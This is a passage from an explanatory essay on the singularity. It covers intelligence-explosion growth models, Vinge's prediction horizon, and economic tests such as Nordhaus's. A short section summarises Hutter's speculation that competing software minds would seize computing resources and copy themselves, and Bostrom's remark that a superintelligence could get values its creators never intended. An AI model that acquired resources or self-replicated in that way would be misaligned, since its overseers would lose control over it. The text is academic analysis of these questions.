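The year and a half is counted from full automation. The paper mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI automates research projects lasting months by mid-2028. If that date slipped to 2040, the year-and-a-half calculation would not change. As of September 2026, Chan and colleagues judged that the gains from automation had not yet reached the threshold for an explosion. Jack Clark is one of them, so he presumably meant something broader when he said a month later that the singularity had begun.

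*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes researchers as divided over whether an intelligence explosion is possible and when one might happen.

The speed explosion is the simplest process with a definite duration. Chalmers quotes a 1996 version by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who assumed that computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers. Once the designers are themselves machines running on the latest computers, each doubling of speed halves the time they need for the next one. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the one after that six months:

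2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 / (1 − ½) = 4 years

If the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The curve is a hyperbola with a returns parameter φ of 2. A process that began in 2030 would end in 2034, and one that began in 2130 would end in 2134. Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021 and later stopped endorsing both that estimate and the argument from hardware trends behind it, but the four-year total does not depend on the starting date.

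A faster machine is not necessarily a more intelligent one, so Chalmers treats the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion as logically independent. He adds that the two would work well together. If each generation were twice as fast and 10% more intelligent than the last, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within four years. Taken literally, this is impossible, because the forty-ninth generation would have less than a quarter of a microsecond to do its work. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out an endless series, but sees no reason to think that human brains are close to the physical limits.

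In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows that growth can reach infinity by a finite date only if the time needed for one trip round the feedback loop, which he calls the generation time, shrinks rapidly towards zero. If the generation time is fixed, growth never reaches infinity, however large the improvement at each step.

If each new generation of machines takes at least a month to make, Yudkowsky's series runs unchanged for its first five doublings, which take nearly four years and make the machines 32 times as fast. After that, their speed doubles once a month. This is ordinary exponential growth, but it still multiplies speed by a factor of about 4,000 each year.

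The choice of threshold matters much less in such a process than it does for Kurzweil. With the one-month minimum, the machines become a thousand times as fast after about 4.3 years and a million times as fast ten months later. Under Kurzweil's 2005 formula, the same thousandfold increase takes about eight years.

### Solomonoff's model

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, worked out a duration that depends on how much people spend. He assumed that computing improves at a rate proportional to the size of the computer science community, and that machines can join this community. In his model, C is the size of the community, humans and machines together, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. R is the rate of spending on machine researchers:

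dC/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = AC

The first equation means that a given budget adds machine researchers faster as computing gets cheaper. Under the second, computing gets cheaper faster as the community grows. Solomonoff set the constant A at (ln 2)/4, about 0.1733, so that the human community working alone would double computing power per dollar every four years. Combining the equations gives x = 1 + A(C² − 1)/(2R), and therefore:

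dC/dt = A(C² − 1)/2 + R

Because of the squared term, C reaches infinity at a finite time T for any positive R. That time is:

T = (2/A) ∫ dC / (C² + 2R/A − 1), integrated from C = 1 to infinity

When R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community. Solomonoff took this to mean ten thousand machines, each with the computing power of a human brain, for $100 million in total.

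| R | Spending per year | T as printed by Solomonoff | T from solving the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | 4.62 years | 4.52 years |
| 0.1 | $10 million | 11.11 years | 11.00 years |
| 0.01 | $1 million | 21.51 years | 21.38 years |

Sandberg repeats the printed figures, which are five to seven weeks too long. The recalculated values of about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years are more accurate, though the error is too small to affect any conclusion. A hundredfold difference in spending changes the duration by less than a factor of five. At $1 billion a year, the equation gives 1.6 years.

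In Solomonoff's own example, the clock starts when ten thousand machines of near-human intelligence cost $100 million, which is later than Sandberg's starting point, when machines first reach that level. Solomonoff guessed that the ten thousand machines would have cost $100 billion in 1985. If prices halved every four years, the cost would fall to $100 million in forty years, by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on would lead to the "infinity point" about eleven years later.

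Solomonoff's figures therefore imply a date of about 2036, which is the onset plus eleven years. He was far less sure of the onset than of the duration. He expected human-level machines to need a general theory of problem solving first, which he thought could take from one to fifty years. If the theory came decades late, the date would move back by decades, with the same eleven years still following the onset.

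The duration still depends on extrapolating a trend, even though the forecast gives no calendar date. Solomonoff noted that his equations require computing to keep getting cheaper, and that for technologies nobody has yet discovered "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". Kurzweil relies on the same faith when he expects engineers to find a new paradigm each time an old one runs out.

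Like Sandberg, Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally. He predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold within the eleven years. In the model, the community reaches that size about six weeks before the infinity.

### Whether the argument is free of dates

Chalmers's phrases "before long" and "soon after" are vague, but they still set time limits. His reply to the commentators makes clear that he needs these limits.

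The economist Robin Hanson objected that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be significant, since ordinary growth in human abilities would lead to superintelligence anyway. He cited the Flynn effect, a rise in average IQ scores of about three points per decade, as one example. Chalmers could answer that this "ignores the crucial temporal element" because his own claim included a time limit. Three centuries of the Flynn effect would add 90 points, which is enough for AI+ at best and far less than the gap between a human and a mouse.

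The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky made the opposite complaint, that the brain may be too complex to emulate any time soon. Chalmers replied that he "was counting on the centuries time frame" to make his premises plausible. He offered a rough schedule, which he admitted was not science, with the rest of this century for simulating individual brain cells and their connections, a second century for any remaining structure that matters to intelligence, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He gave a similar answer to the engineer Igor Aleksander, who thought human-level AI was far off. Chalmers wrote that this might count against human-level AI within years or perhaps decades, but not much against it within centuries.

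The limit therefore has to be short enough to exclude ordinary growth and long enough to allow for slow science. A few centuries meets both requirements, so Chalmers's full argument avoids precise dates but still has a deadline. On his rough schedule, human-level AI should exist by about 2300, a date nobody alive today could live to see.

However, only the first premise has a time limit that starts from the present. Without that premise, the remaining claim is that if machines reach human level, superintelligence will follow within decades unless a defeater intervenes. This has a time limit but no calendar date. It is also a weaker claim, since it leaves open whether machines will ever reach human level.

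Even "within decades" may be the wrong kind of limit. After reading the reply, Hanson proposed in *When Is "Soon"?* that forecasters should compare the timing of the event with that of some other process that matters. If a patient will die of cancer "soon", it matters whether they die before a cure is found or before their children grow up. Hanson argues that if all of society speeds up together, people could live through a hundred thousand years' worth of change in three centuries and handle it much as their ancestors did. The danger that worries Chalmers arises only if some machines get far ahead of everyone else.

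Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. The definition needs neither a calendar date nor a fixed number of decades. To apply it, though, someone has to estimate how long the same advances would have taken without the acceleration, and the obvious basis for that estimate is the past rate of progress.

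## The singularity as a limit on prediction

The idea of an intelligence explosion is about how superintelligence would arrive. Vinge was more concerned with what comes afterwards, which he thought people cannot foresee because minds greater than their own will be making the decisions.

### Vinge's argument

In his 1993 essay, Vinge argued that animals can adapt, but often only as fast as natural selection, which tests each variation in the real world. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can imagine the results of an action before taking it. Vinge expected machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds to differ from us as radically as we differ from the lower animals, at which point "our old models must be discarded".

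Vinge did not think that speed alone would account for the whole difference between human and superhuman minds. He called a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weakly superhuman", and doubted that a dog's mind, however fast it ran, would reach any human insight in a thousand years of thinking. A strongly superhuman mind would be qualitatively better, though he found it hard to say how. In a 2008 interview recounted in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), he said that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon.

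The goldfish example shows that such gaps exist, but not that there is another one above us. Chess provides a more direct argument. A weak player who could reliably predict a champion's moves could play those moves and be just as strong. The weak player must therefore be unable to predict at least some of them, but can still predict with great confidence that the champion will win.

### The black-hole comparison

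Not even light can escape from inside a black hole's boundary, the event horizon, so no information about the interior reaches anyone outside. Vinge's 1983 comparison was with the singularity, which lies at the centre. Replying to his critics in 1998, he explained that he meant "a place where a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description becomes necessary, and not that anything would become infinite.

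By the 2008 interview he was also using the event horizon as a metaphor, which suits his claim less well. A commenter on *FAI FAQ draft*, an online introduction to the singularity, pointed out that physics still works at an event horizon. Physicists can predict what happens to an object that crosses it, and their theory fails only at or near the singularity.

An event horizon also has a definite location that can be calculated. For a black hole with the mass of the Sun, it is about three kilometres from the centre. There is no such formula for a horizon in history. No information reaches us from any part of the future, so its absence does not distinguish the time after the singularity from the time before it. We forecast with models, so one period can be harder to foresee than another only if our models work less well for that period.

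### Whose horizon it is

How well a model works depends on who uses it and when. Nobody in 1800 could have described the internet of 2000, but a computer scientist in 1990 could have made a fair attempt. This kind of horizon moves further into the future as people approach it.

The roboticist Hans Moravec raised this point with Vinge at a conference in 1982. As Vinge recalled in the interview with Orban, Moravec agreed with everything except the word "singularity", because the transition would seem smooth to anyone taking part in it. "I intend to ride that curve," Moravec told him. Vinge still thought minds smarter than ours would be beyond our understanding, but he conceded that this might not matter if we became smarter along the way.

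In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter describes how an intelligence explosion would look from outside and from inside. He imagines ordinary humans watching a society of software minds that run on ever faster computers. For a while the humans could record events and replay them in slow motion, but they would fall further behind. If the society ran a thousand times faster than they did, one day's recording would take almost three years to watch. Eventually their recording equipment could not keep up, and they could monitor only coarse statistical properties. The society might come to look like random noise, because maximally compressed information is indistinguishable from noise.

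If the computers sped up the software minds and their surroundings equally, the minds would notice only that the outside world was slowing down. Hutter points out that this reverses what happens at a black hole, where an astronaut who falls in reaches the singularity in a finite time by their own clock, while a distant observer sees the fall slow down and never finish. In a hyperbolic speed-up, an infinite time passes for the insiders during a finite time outside. In Yudkowsky's four-year series, for example, each doubling takes two years by the machines' own clock, so they would live through an infinite future in four calendar years.

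If the insiders notice nothing and the outsiders see only noise, an intelligence explosion could happen without anyone recognizing it. Hutter calls these scenarios caricatures, but they show that the phrase "the point past which nobody can see" is incomplete without a specified observer.

The claim that the singularity limits prediction has a definite meaning if it refers to unenhanced people alive today. But the event it describes may not be very special, since there was also a limit to what people in 1800 could predict. Vinge's comparison with the goldfish suggests a stronger version, in which the singularity brings developments that unenhanced people could not understand even afterwards. Someone from 1800 could not have predicted the internet but could have understood an explanation of it, whereas no explanation would help the goldfish. This stronger limit comes from the capacity of human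 minds, so it doesn't recede merely because time passes.

### A horizon that can be calculated

Prediction can also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with superior minds. Sandberg describes a model published by Kay Hamacher in 2006, in which a market produces a prediction horizon that one can calculate. Hamacher objected that models of the singularity by Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil left out competition and problems of coordination. He used a "cobweb" model, in which buyers and sellers keep reacting to each other:

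p_(t+1) = D(q_t) and q_(t+1) = S⁻¹(p_(t+1))

Here q_t is the quantity on sale in period t. The demand curve D gives the price p for that quantity, and the supply curve S gives the quantity producers offer in the next period at that price. Depending on the two curves, the market settles down, repeats a cycle or behaves chaotically. In the chaotic case, small errors in measuring today's market grow exponentially.

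A simple example, which is not Hamacher's own, shows how to calculate the horizon. Suppose the price is 1 − q, so it falls as the quantity rises, and producers offer the quantity 4p(1 − p). Supply then rises with the price up to a point and falls beyond it, as when well-paid workers choose shorter hours. Together the two rules give:

q_(t+1) = 4q_t(1 − q_t)

If δ₀ is a small initial error, then after t periods it has typically grown to about δ₀e^(λt). The constant λ is called the Lyapunov exponent, and in this market it equals ln 2, about 0.693, which means that errors double each period on average. If Δ is the largest error a forecaster can tolerate, the horizon T is:

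T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

Suppose the forecaster measures the quantity to within 0.001 and can tolerate an error of 0.1. The error can grow a hundredfold before it reaches that limit, so T = ln 100 / 0.693, or about 6.6 periods. If the measurement is ten times as accurate, T is about 10 periods. The table shows a market that starts at 0.3 and two forecasts that start from slightly wrong values.

| Period | Actual quantity | Forecast starting 0.001 too high | Forecast starting 0.0001 too high |
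|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3010 | 0.3001 |
| 3 | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.994 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.258 | 0.314 |
| 7 | 0.872 | 0.765 | 0.862 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.719 | 0.475 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.620 | 0.010 |
| 11 | 0.166 | 0.942 | 0.038 |

The less accurate forecast first misses by more than 0.1 in period 7 and the more accurate one in period 11, close to what the formula predicts. Even measuring a million times more accurately would extend the horizon by only about 20 periods.

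This horizon is definite and measurable, but it is a distance from the present, not a fixed date. If forecasters can always predict twenty years ahead, those in 2030 can predict as far as 2050 and those in 2040 as far as 2060, so they never reach the limit. For the limit to stay at 2050, their range would have to shrink to ten years by 2040 and to nothing by 2050.

Hamacher's model gives some reason to expect prediction to become harder. According to Sandberg, a prediction horizon became more likely as Hamacher varied the model's parameters to imitate substitution, in which new goods replace old ones. But this does not mean that the horizon closes in on one date. Sandberg found few models of future predictability and was not surprised, since experts are usually poor at long-term forecasting even without a singularity.

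Even in a chaotic market, long-run averages and frequencies can remain predictable past the horizon. Nobody could say what quantity the example market will offer in period 50, but for almost any starting point, the quantity averages 0.5 over the long run and is below 0.1 about a fifth of the time.

### What can be known past the horizon

Vinge's predictions conflict with the claim, taken literally, that nothing can be known about life after the singularity. In his 1993 essay, he wrote that science fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future", and that he could offer only analogies for the months after the event. But later in the essay, he expected superhuman minds to communicate at rates far beyond speech, copy and merge parts of themselves, and expand or shrink their self-awareness to fit the problem at hand, and he called these essential features of the singularity.

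In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did. One of them, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, regretted in *Singularity and Predictability* (1998) that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition. He took this to mean that we cannot know anything about the world after the singularity, not just that we know little about it. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because they could not anticipate the effects of their actions.

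Bostrom thought some predictions were reasonable. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences were competing, one could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. He also suggested that a superintelligence would have the power to reshape the world to suit its values, so one could forecast the outcome by working out what values its creators would give it.

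Bostrom recognised that this last method has weaknesses. The creators might give the machine values they did not intend. Even if we knew its values, it might be hard to calculate what arrangement of matter would satisfy them best, or to imagine what living in such a world would be like. But we would still know something about the general direction.

Hutter argues that competition makes some features of a society of software minds predictable, whatever goals its first members have. Minds that want computing resources will tend to acquire more of them and spread, until most of the society consists of minds that compete for resources. He expects competition to make these minds more like AIXI, a mathematically defined agent that would make the best possible decisions if it had unlimited computing power. No real computer could run AIXI, but mathematicians can still study how it would behave. Hutter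 thinks it would probably copy itself if it believed that copies would serve its goals. His conclusions depend on real minds coming to resemble AIXI, which he does not prove. But they show that people can reason about an agent far more intelligent than themselves if they know what it is trying to do.

Kurzweil thinks people today can have "meaningful insights" into life after the singularity, because physicists have learned about black holes without having been inside one. Physicists can learn about the inside of a black hole because they have a well-tested theory that continues to apply past the event horizon. The best candidates for principles that would still apply after the singularity are the laws of physics, which limit any mind, and perhaps the effects of competition. Neither would support forecasts as detailed as Kurzweil's about how people will live.

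In his replies, Vinge accepted the physicist Michael Nielsen's counterexamples to his earlier suggestion that any goal would be attainable after the singularity if humans could state it and objectively measure success. Hanson had argued that once a creature reaches a human level of understanding, it can grasp higher levels at least in general terms, though perhaps slowly. Vinge said he had no decisive answer, only an intuition that Hanson was wrong. He also now found it more plausible that the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human's and simply have extraordinarily good intuition.

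Vinge continued to favour the strong claim, but defended a milder one, that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. Hanson wrote during the discussion that this was hard to object to, and that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". The milder claim is coherent, and it allows Vinge to speculate about superhuman minds without contradicting himself. But it is much less dramatic than the strong claim, and it does not specify how much less people would understand.

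### The date in Vinge's version

In the 1998 replies, Vinge reduced his idea to two claims. The first is that people could plausibly create superhuman intelligence if technical progress continued for another few years. The second is that its existence would make progress qualitatively less understandable. Only the first claim includes a timescale, which depends on progress continuing. The second is about what happens once superhuman minds arrive, so it would mean the same whether they arrived in 2030 or 3000.

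In his 1993 essay, Vinge gives his range of 2005 to 2030 in parentheses and bases the forecast largely on the trend in computer hardware. The argument that we cannot foresee the acts of greater minds does not depend on the trend or the range. It does require a standard for understanding, which Vinge did not supply. One possible standard is whether unenhanced experts could follow a superhuman mind's reasons if they had unlimited time and a patient explanation.

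## The singularity as a change in economic growth

Population and economic output are easier to measure than understanding is, and scholars have estimates of both going back many centuries. Some economists and physicists have therefore looked in those estimates for a singularity, in the form of a sharp change in how fast population or output grows. If a singularity is a change of that kind, two people with the same statistics should be able to agree on whether one has happened.

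### Kremer's model

The economist Michael Kremer published a widely quoted model of this type in 1993. It assumes that a larger population produces more inventions, which everyone can use. Better technology supports more people, so the population grows until income per person falls back to subsistence level.

Sandberg gives the equations. L is the population, A the level of technology and Y total output, while Y₀, B and α are constants, with α between 0 and 1:

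Y = Y₀(AL)^(1−α), with Y/L fixed at subsistence

dA/dt = BLA

Under the first equation, extra people lower output per person unless technology improves, so technology sets the size of the population. Under the second, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people. Combining them gives:

dL/dt = cL², where c = B(1 − α)/α

This is the growth equation from the first section with φ = 2, so the population follows a hyperbola:

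L = 1 / (c(T − t))

T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. The growth rate at any moment is 1/(T − t), so the time left until T is one divided by the growth rate. When a population on this curve is growing at 1% a year, T is 100 years away, and when it is growing at 2%, T is 50 years away. Anyone who can measure the growth rate can calculate T without choosing a threshold.

The equations in Kurzweil's appendix do not reach infinity at a finite date, because they assume that the resources people devote to computing grow at a steady rate, regardless of how much people know. Sandberg questions this assumption. One might expect a society that knows more to be richer and to spend more. If spending rose in proportion to knowledge, the equations would have the same form as Kremer's and would reach infinity at a finite date.

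Kremer tested his model against history and found that the growth rate of the world's population had been roughly proportional to its size. That is some evidence for the model, though estimates of ancient populations are imprecise.

### Friday 13 November 2026

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois fitted a hyperbola to data on the world's population. They published the result in *Science* as "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026".

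Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that people might be different, because they communicate and can work together against their environment. A larger population might then grow faster. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the best fit:

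N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. Since the exponent is so close to 1, this is almost exactly Kremer's curve. The formula typically differed from the estimates by about 7%. As *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* explains, 2026.87 corresponds to 13 November, which gave the paper its title. The margin of error was five and a half years either way, so the formula could not predict the exact day.

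The three joked that because technology had always kept up with population, their great-great-grandchildren would be squeezed to death rather than starve. They also argued seriously for lowering the birth rate to match the death rate.

The table compares their formula with the United Nations' estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Estimated population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
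| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |

For about thirty years, the world's population was larger than the formula predicted. Umpleby's 1987 paper in *Science* was called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the mathematician Brad Willms finds that the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. Yet Sandberg writes that the hyperbola stopped fitting after 1970.

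The two statements are compatible because one concerns the number of people and the other the growth rate. World population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and then began to fall. Under the formula, it should have kept rising, to 2.7% in 1990 and 3.8% in 2000. The actual rate in 2000 was below 1.5%. When growth began to slow, the population was larger than the formula predicted, and it remained so until the 1990s.

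On 13 November 2026 about 8.3 billion people were alive. The formula gives 179 billion for the same day a year earlier.

The curve failed because people had fewer children as they became richer (the demographic transition). In a report on whether very fast growth could arrive by 2100, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy finds that this broke the link from higher output to more people. Until then, labour, capital and technology had all increased as output rose, and together they gave increasing returns, which capital and technology alone did not. Income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years.

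Sandberg reports that the systems theorist Francis Heylighen tried to defend the hyperbolic model of growth. Heylighen argued that parents who have fewer children invest more in each one, so better-educated people could speed up technology even as population growth slows. If so, income per person should have started to grow faster, but there is little sign of that in 150 years of constant growth.

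In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) treats the episode as a warning to anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but extending the trend would have been a mistake. Thorstad argues that people who expect machine intelligence to grow by many orders of magnitude must show both that its growth is fast now and that it will last.

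The warning is fair, but the population curve failed for a specific reason that might not apply to machines. If machines could do all the work that people do, higher output would again lead to more workers, because factories could build them. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the economic models and finds that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate. Sandberg also describes an extension of Kremer's model in which research uses capital as well as labour, and output can reach infinity at a finite date even if the population never grows. Whether it does depends on how strongly research responds to capital and to past discoveries, which we can't learn from a date fitted to past population.

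### What infinity means in a growth formula

In 2001 the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted world population, economic output and financial data with curves that reach infinity at a finite date. They allowed for oscillations that speed up as the date approaches, a pattern physicists also find in materials about to break.

Like Sandberg, they did not expect anything to become infinite. He quotes their view that singularities are "always mathematical idealisations of natural phenomena" and foreshadow an abrupt change of regime. He compares these singularities to the infinities in Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, which mark where those theories stop applying.

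Read this way, the 1960 formula was partly right, because population growth could not and did not continue as it had for two thousand years. But the change came more than fifty years before the fitted date, which was at best the latest date by which the old pattern had to end. The formula also did not predict what would follow. Growth slowed, whereas people who hear "singularity" expect a leap forward.

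Johansen and Sornette drew the stronger conclusion that no familiar kind of innovation could prevent the end of the present era, because innovation itself contributes to the accelerating growth. This follows only if growth stays on the accelerating curve, and population growth stopped following that curve when families became smaller.

Sandberg describes a similar model of cities by the physicist Geoffrey West and his colleagues. Larger cities produce more wealth and innovation per person, so a city's growth would become infinite at a finite date. The modellers expect resources to run out first, causing a collapse unless a major innovation resets the process and postpones the singularity. Each reset starts from a larger city, so the next crisis comes sooner. If output rises as the 1.2 power of size, a city 32 times as large has half as much time before its next crisis.

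### Hanson's growth modes

Growth can also change regime without any infinity. Hanson studied estimates of world output over the past two million years and found that a few exponential modes fitted them better than a hyperbola did. Sandberg gives the doubling times:

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
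| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

Within each mode, the economy grows at a roughly constant rate. New technology then moves it to a much faster mode in less time than it previously took to double.

The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years comes from Hanson's fitted curve, not from observed growth. Doubling that fast means growing by almost 12% a year, which the world economy has never done. In Hanson's model the modes overlap, and total growth approaches the industrial rate only as industry takes over from farming.

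Another jump of the same proportions would make the economy double every nine to sixteen days. Hanson's separate economic model of machine intelligence gives doubling times of months, which would still be far faster than any growth on record. He suggested that the next transition might come this century, assuming each growth mode lasts for about the same number of doublings. Only two transitions have been completed, so this is weak grounds for a date.

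Hanson defines a singularity, without reference to a date, as a jump of about a hundredfold in the growth rate within one doubling time of the old economy. By this definition there have already been two, the beginnings of farming and of industry, and economists could recognise a third from ordinary statistics. It need not involve intelligent machines, although Hanson thinks they are a likely cause.

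### Nordhaus's tests

The Yale economist William Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asked what economic data should look like if a singularity were approaching. He defined a singularity as economic growth above 20% a year, which doubles output in less than four years.

Fast computers do not guarantee fast growth, because an economy also needs labour, energy and materials. Nordhaus argues that the effect on growth depends on how easily producers can replace these with "information capital", such as computers and software. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 1.25 means that when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital, firms use 1.25% more capital per worker.

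If the elasticity is below 1, the scarce inputs take a growing share of spending, and better computers eventually make little difference to growth. If it is above 1, information capital takes over, and the economy becomes little more than information capital producing more of itself. The growth rate g then approaches:

g = h + be^(ht)

Here h is the steady rate at which information capital improves, and b is a constant. In Nordhaus's example, with an elasticity of 1.25, a fixed labour force and h at 10% a year, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. Hanson notes in *Failed Singularity Model* that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation never changes.

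Nordhaus calls such growth unbounded, but it is a double exponential like the one in Kurzweil's appendix, so he too has to choose a threshold. He chooses 20%, which anyone can check against published statistics.

He ran six tests on American data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015.

| What should happen before a singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result | Projected date |
|---|---|---|---|
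| Elasticity between labour and capital is above 1 | Close to 1, and too uncertain to place on either side | Ambiguous | None |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Failed | None |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Passed weakly | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Capital rises ever faster relative to output | The ratio fell slowly, then stayed almost constant | Failed | None |
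| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Rising, though the share of computers had recently fallen | Passed weakly | More than a century away |
| Industries outside information technology show hidden gains from it | No broad acceleration | Failed | None |

The last test addresses the claim, made by Google's chief economist Hal Varian and others, that official statistics miss much of what Silicon Valley produces. If airlines were getting much better software than the statistics recorded, the gains should still appear as higher productivity in air travel.

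Nordhaus gave dates only for the two tests that passed. He extended each trend until it reached 80%, the level at which growth in his simulation becomes visibly explosive, and concluded that the singularity "is not near". His projections are straight-line extensions, which he calls primitive. They assume the trends will not speed up, although his model predicts they would.

### The figures for 2026

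American productivity growth has picked up since Nordhaus wrote. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. It was 2.4% higher than a year earlier, a rate at which it would double in 29 years. It has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and an average of 2.2% since 1947. Productivity growth has therefore returned to about its post-war average, well short of the acceleration Nordhaus was looking for.

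A single quarter proves very little. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put productivity growth at only 0.8% and 1.4% in the first two quarters of 2026. *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported the first estimate for the third quarter, which was more than a percentage point below the revised figure. In March the bureau put growth in the third quarter of 2025 at 5.2%, but it must have lowered that figure too, since it now describes 4.9% as the highest rate since 2020.

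Labour's share of output is closer to what Nordhaus's model predicts. It fell to 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, leaving 47.3% for everything else. If that remainder grew at the rate Nordhaus used, it would reach 80% in about seventy years, close to his date of 2100. His model also predicts that wages will rise ever faster even as labour's share shrinks, because total output grows so rapidly. Hourly pay, however, rose by only 0.7% after inflation over the past year. Nordhaus also warned that economists do not fully understand why capital's share has risen, and that housing and measurement errors may explain much of the rise.

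The Bureau's release does not cover investment or the stock of capital, so it provides no new data for the tests that depend on them. High investment would be ambiguous evidence in any case, because a new data centre counts towards output when a company builds it, whether or not its computers ever replace any labour.

Slow growth today is also weak evidence against a later singularity. In Nordhaus's simulation, decades of unremarkable growth come before the explosion. The American figures are even weaker evidence about the other versions of the idea. Sandberg thinks historical growth data probably cannot support or refute either an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon, because neither has to develop from a long-running trend. Thorstad also treats the economic claims as separate from, and weaker than, the claim that there will be an intelligence explosion.

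An explosion might not show up in these statistics at first. If better machines added a few tenths of a percentage point to a year's productivity growth, economists could easily miss it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first published its yearly figure for the third quarter of 2026 in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, and later revised that figure up by a few tenths of a point.

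## The objection that the word has no single meaning

Nordhaus defined a singularity as economic growth above 20% a year, which allowed him to test for one. Anyone who prefers another definition can accept all his figures and still reject his conclusion. Some critics think no definition can solve this problem, because "the singularity" refers to several predictions that have little in common. If they are right, evidence can't support or refute the singularity as a single idea.

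### Three schools

Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion, but he argued much of the critics' case himself in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), which supports his work. He divided writers on the singularity into three schools and attributed to each a modest "core claim" and a bolder "strong claim".

The core claim of Kurzweil's school, accelerating change, is that people expect about as much change as they have already seen in their lives, but should expect more because technological progress speeds up further progress. Its strong claim is that technology follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when AI and other inventions will arrive.

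Yudkowsky calls Vinge's prediction horizon the "event horizon". The view's core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, so a technology that improves on human intelligence will make the future different in kind. The strong claim is that nobody can know what a superhuman mind would do without being at least as intelligent, so the future after such a mind appears is absolutely unpredictable.

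The core claim of the intelligence explosion is that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that increases intelligence feeds back on itself. The strong version likens this feedback to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. The outcome depends on whether that average is above or below one. At 0.9, a single improvement leads to ten in total and the process dies out, while at 1.1, the fiftieth round alone brings over a hundred.

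The three core claims are compatible, and Yudkowsky thinks they support one another, but the strong claims tend to contradict one another. His example is someone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099. The strong horizon claim rules out such predictions, because making them would require outguessing a superior mind. The strong explosion claim implies that they underestimate the pace of progress, which will run at the speed of transistors once machines do the thinking.

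Kurzweil's timetable has the same problem, since he expects human-level AI in 2029 and then projects the price of computing for another sixteen years. The intelligence explosion and event horizon schools, which Yudkowsky's example does not compare, also conflict. Forecasting that superhuman machines will design still better ones means predicting how superhuman minds will behave, and under the strong horizon claim no one can do that.

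Evidence for one strong claim can therefore be evidence against another. If computing stayed exactly on Kurzweil's curve for decades after machines passed human level, he would be right and the strong explosion claim would be wrong. The question of whether "the singularity" had happened would then have no clear answer.

Yudkowsky complained that people mash the schools together into "Singularity paste", and they still do. CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post by a sceptical computer scientist at Princeton, first describes the singularity as a time when machine intelligence explodes in capability. A few lines later it calls the singularity technological change too rapid to understand, and then a "cultural event horizon". Specialists mix the meanings too. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) credits von Neumann with calling the intelligence explosion a singularity, although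 Ulam's sentence reporting his remark does not mention machines, and Good published the phrase "intelligence explosion" seven years later.

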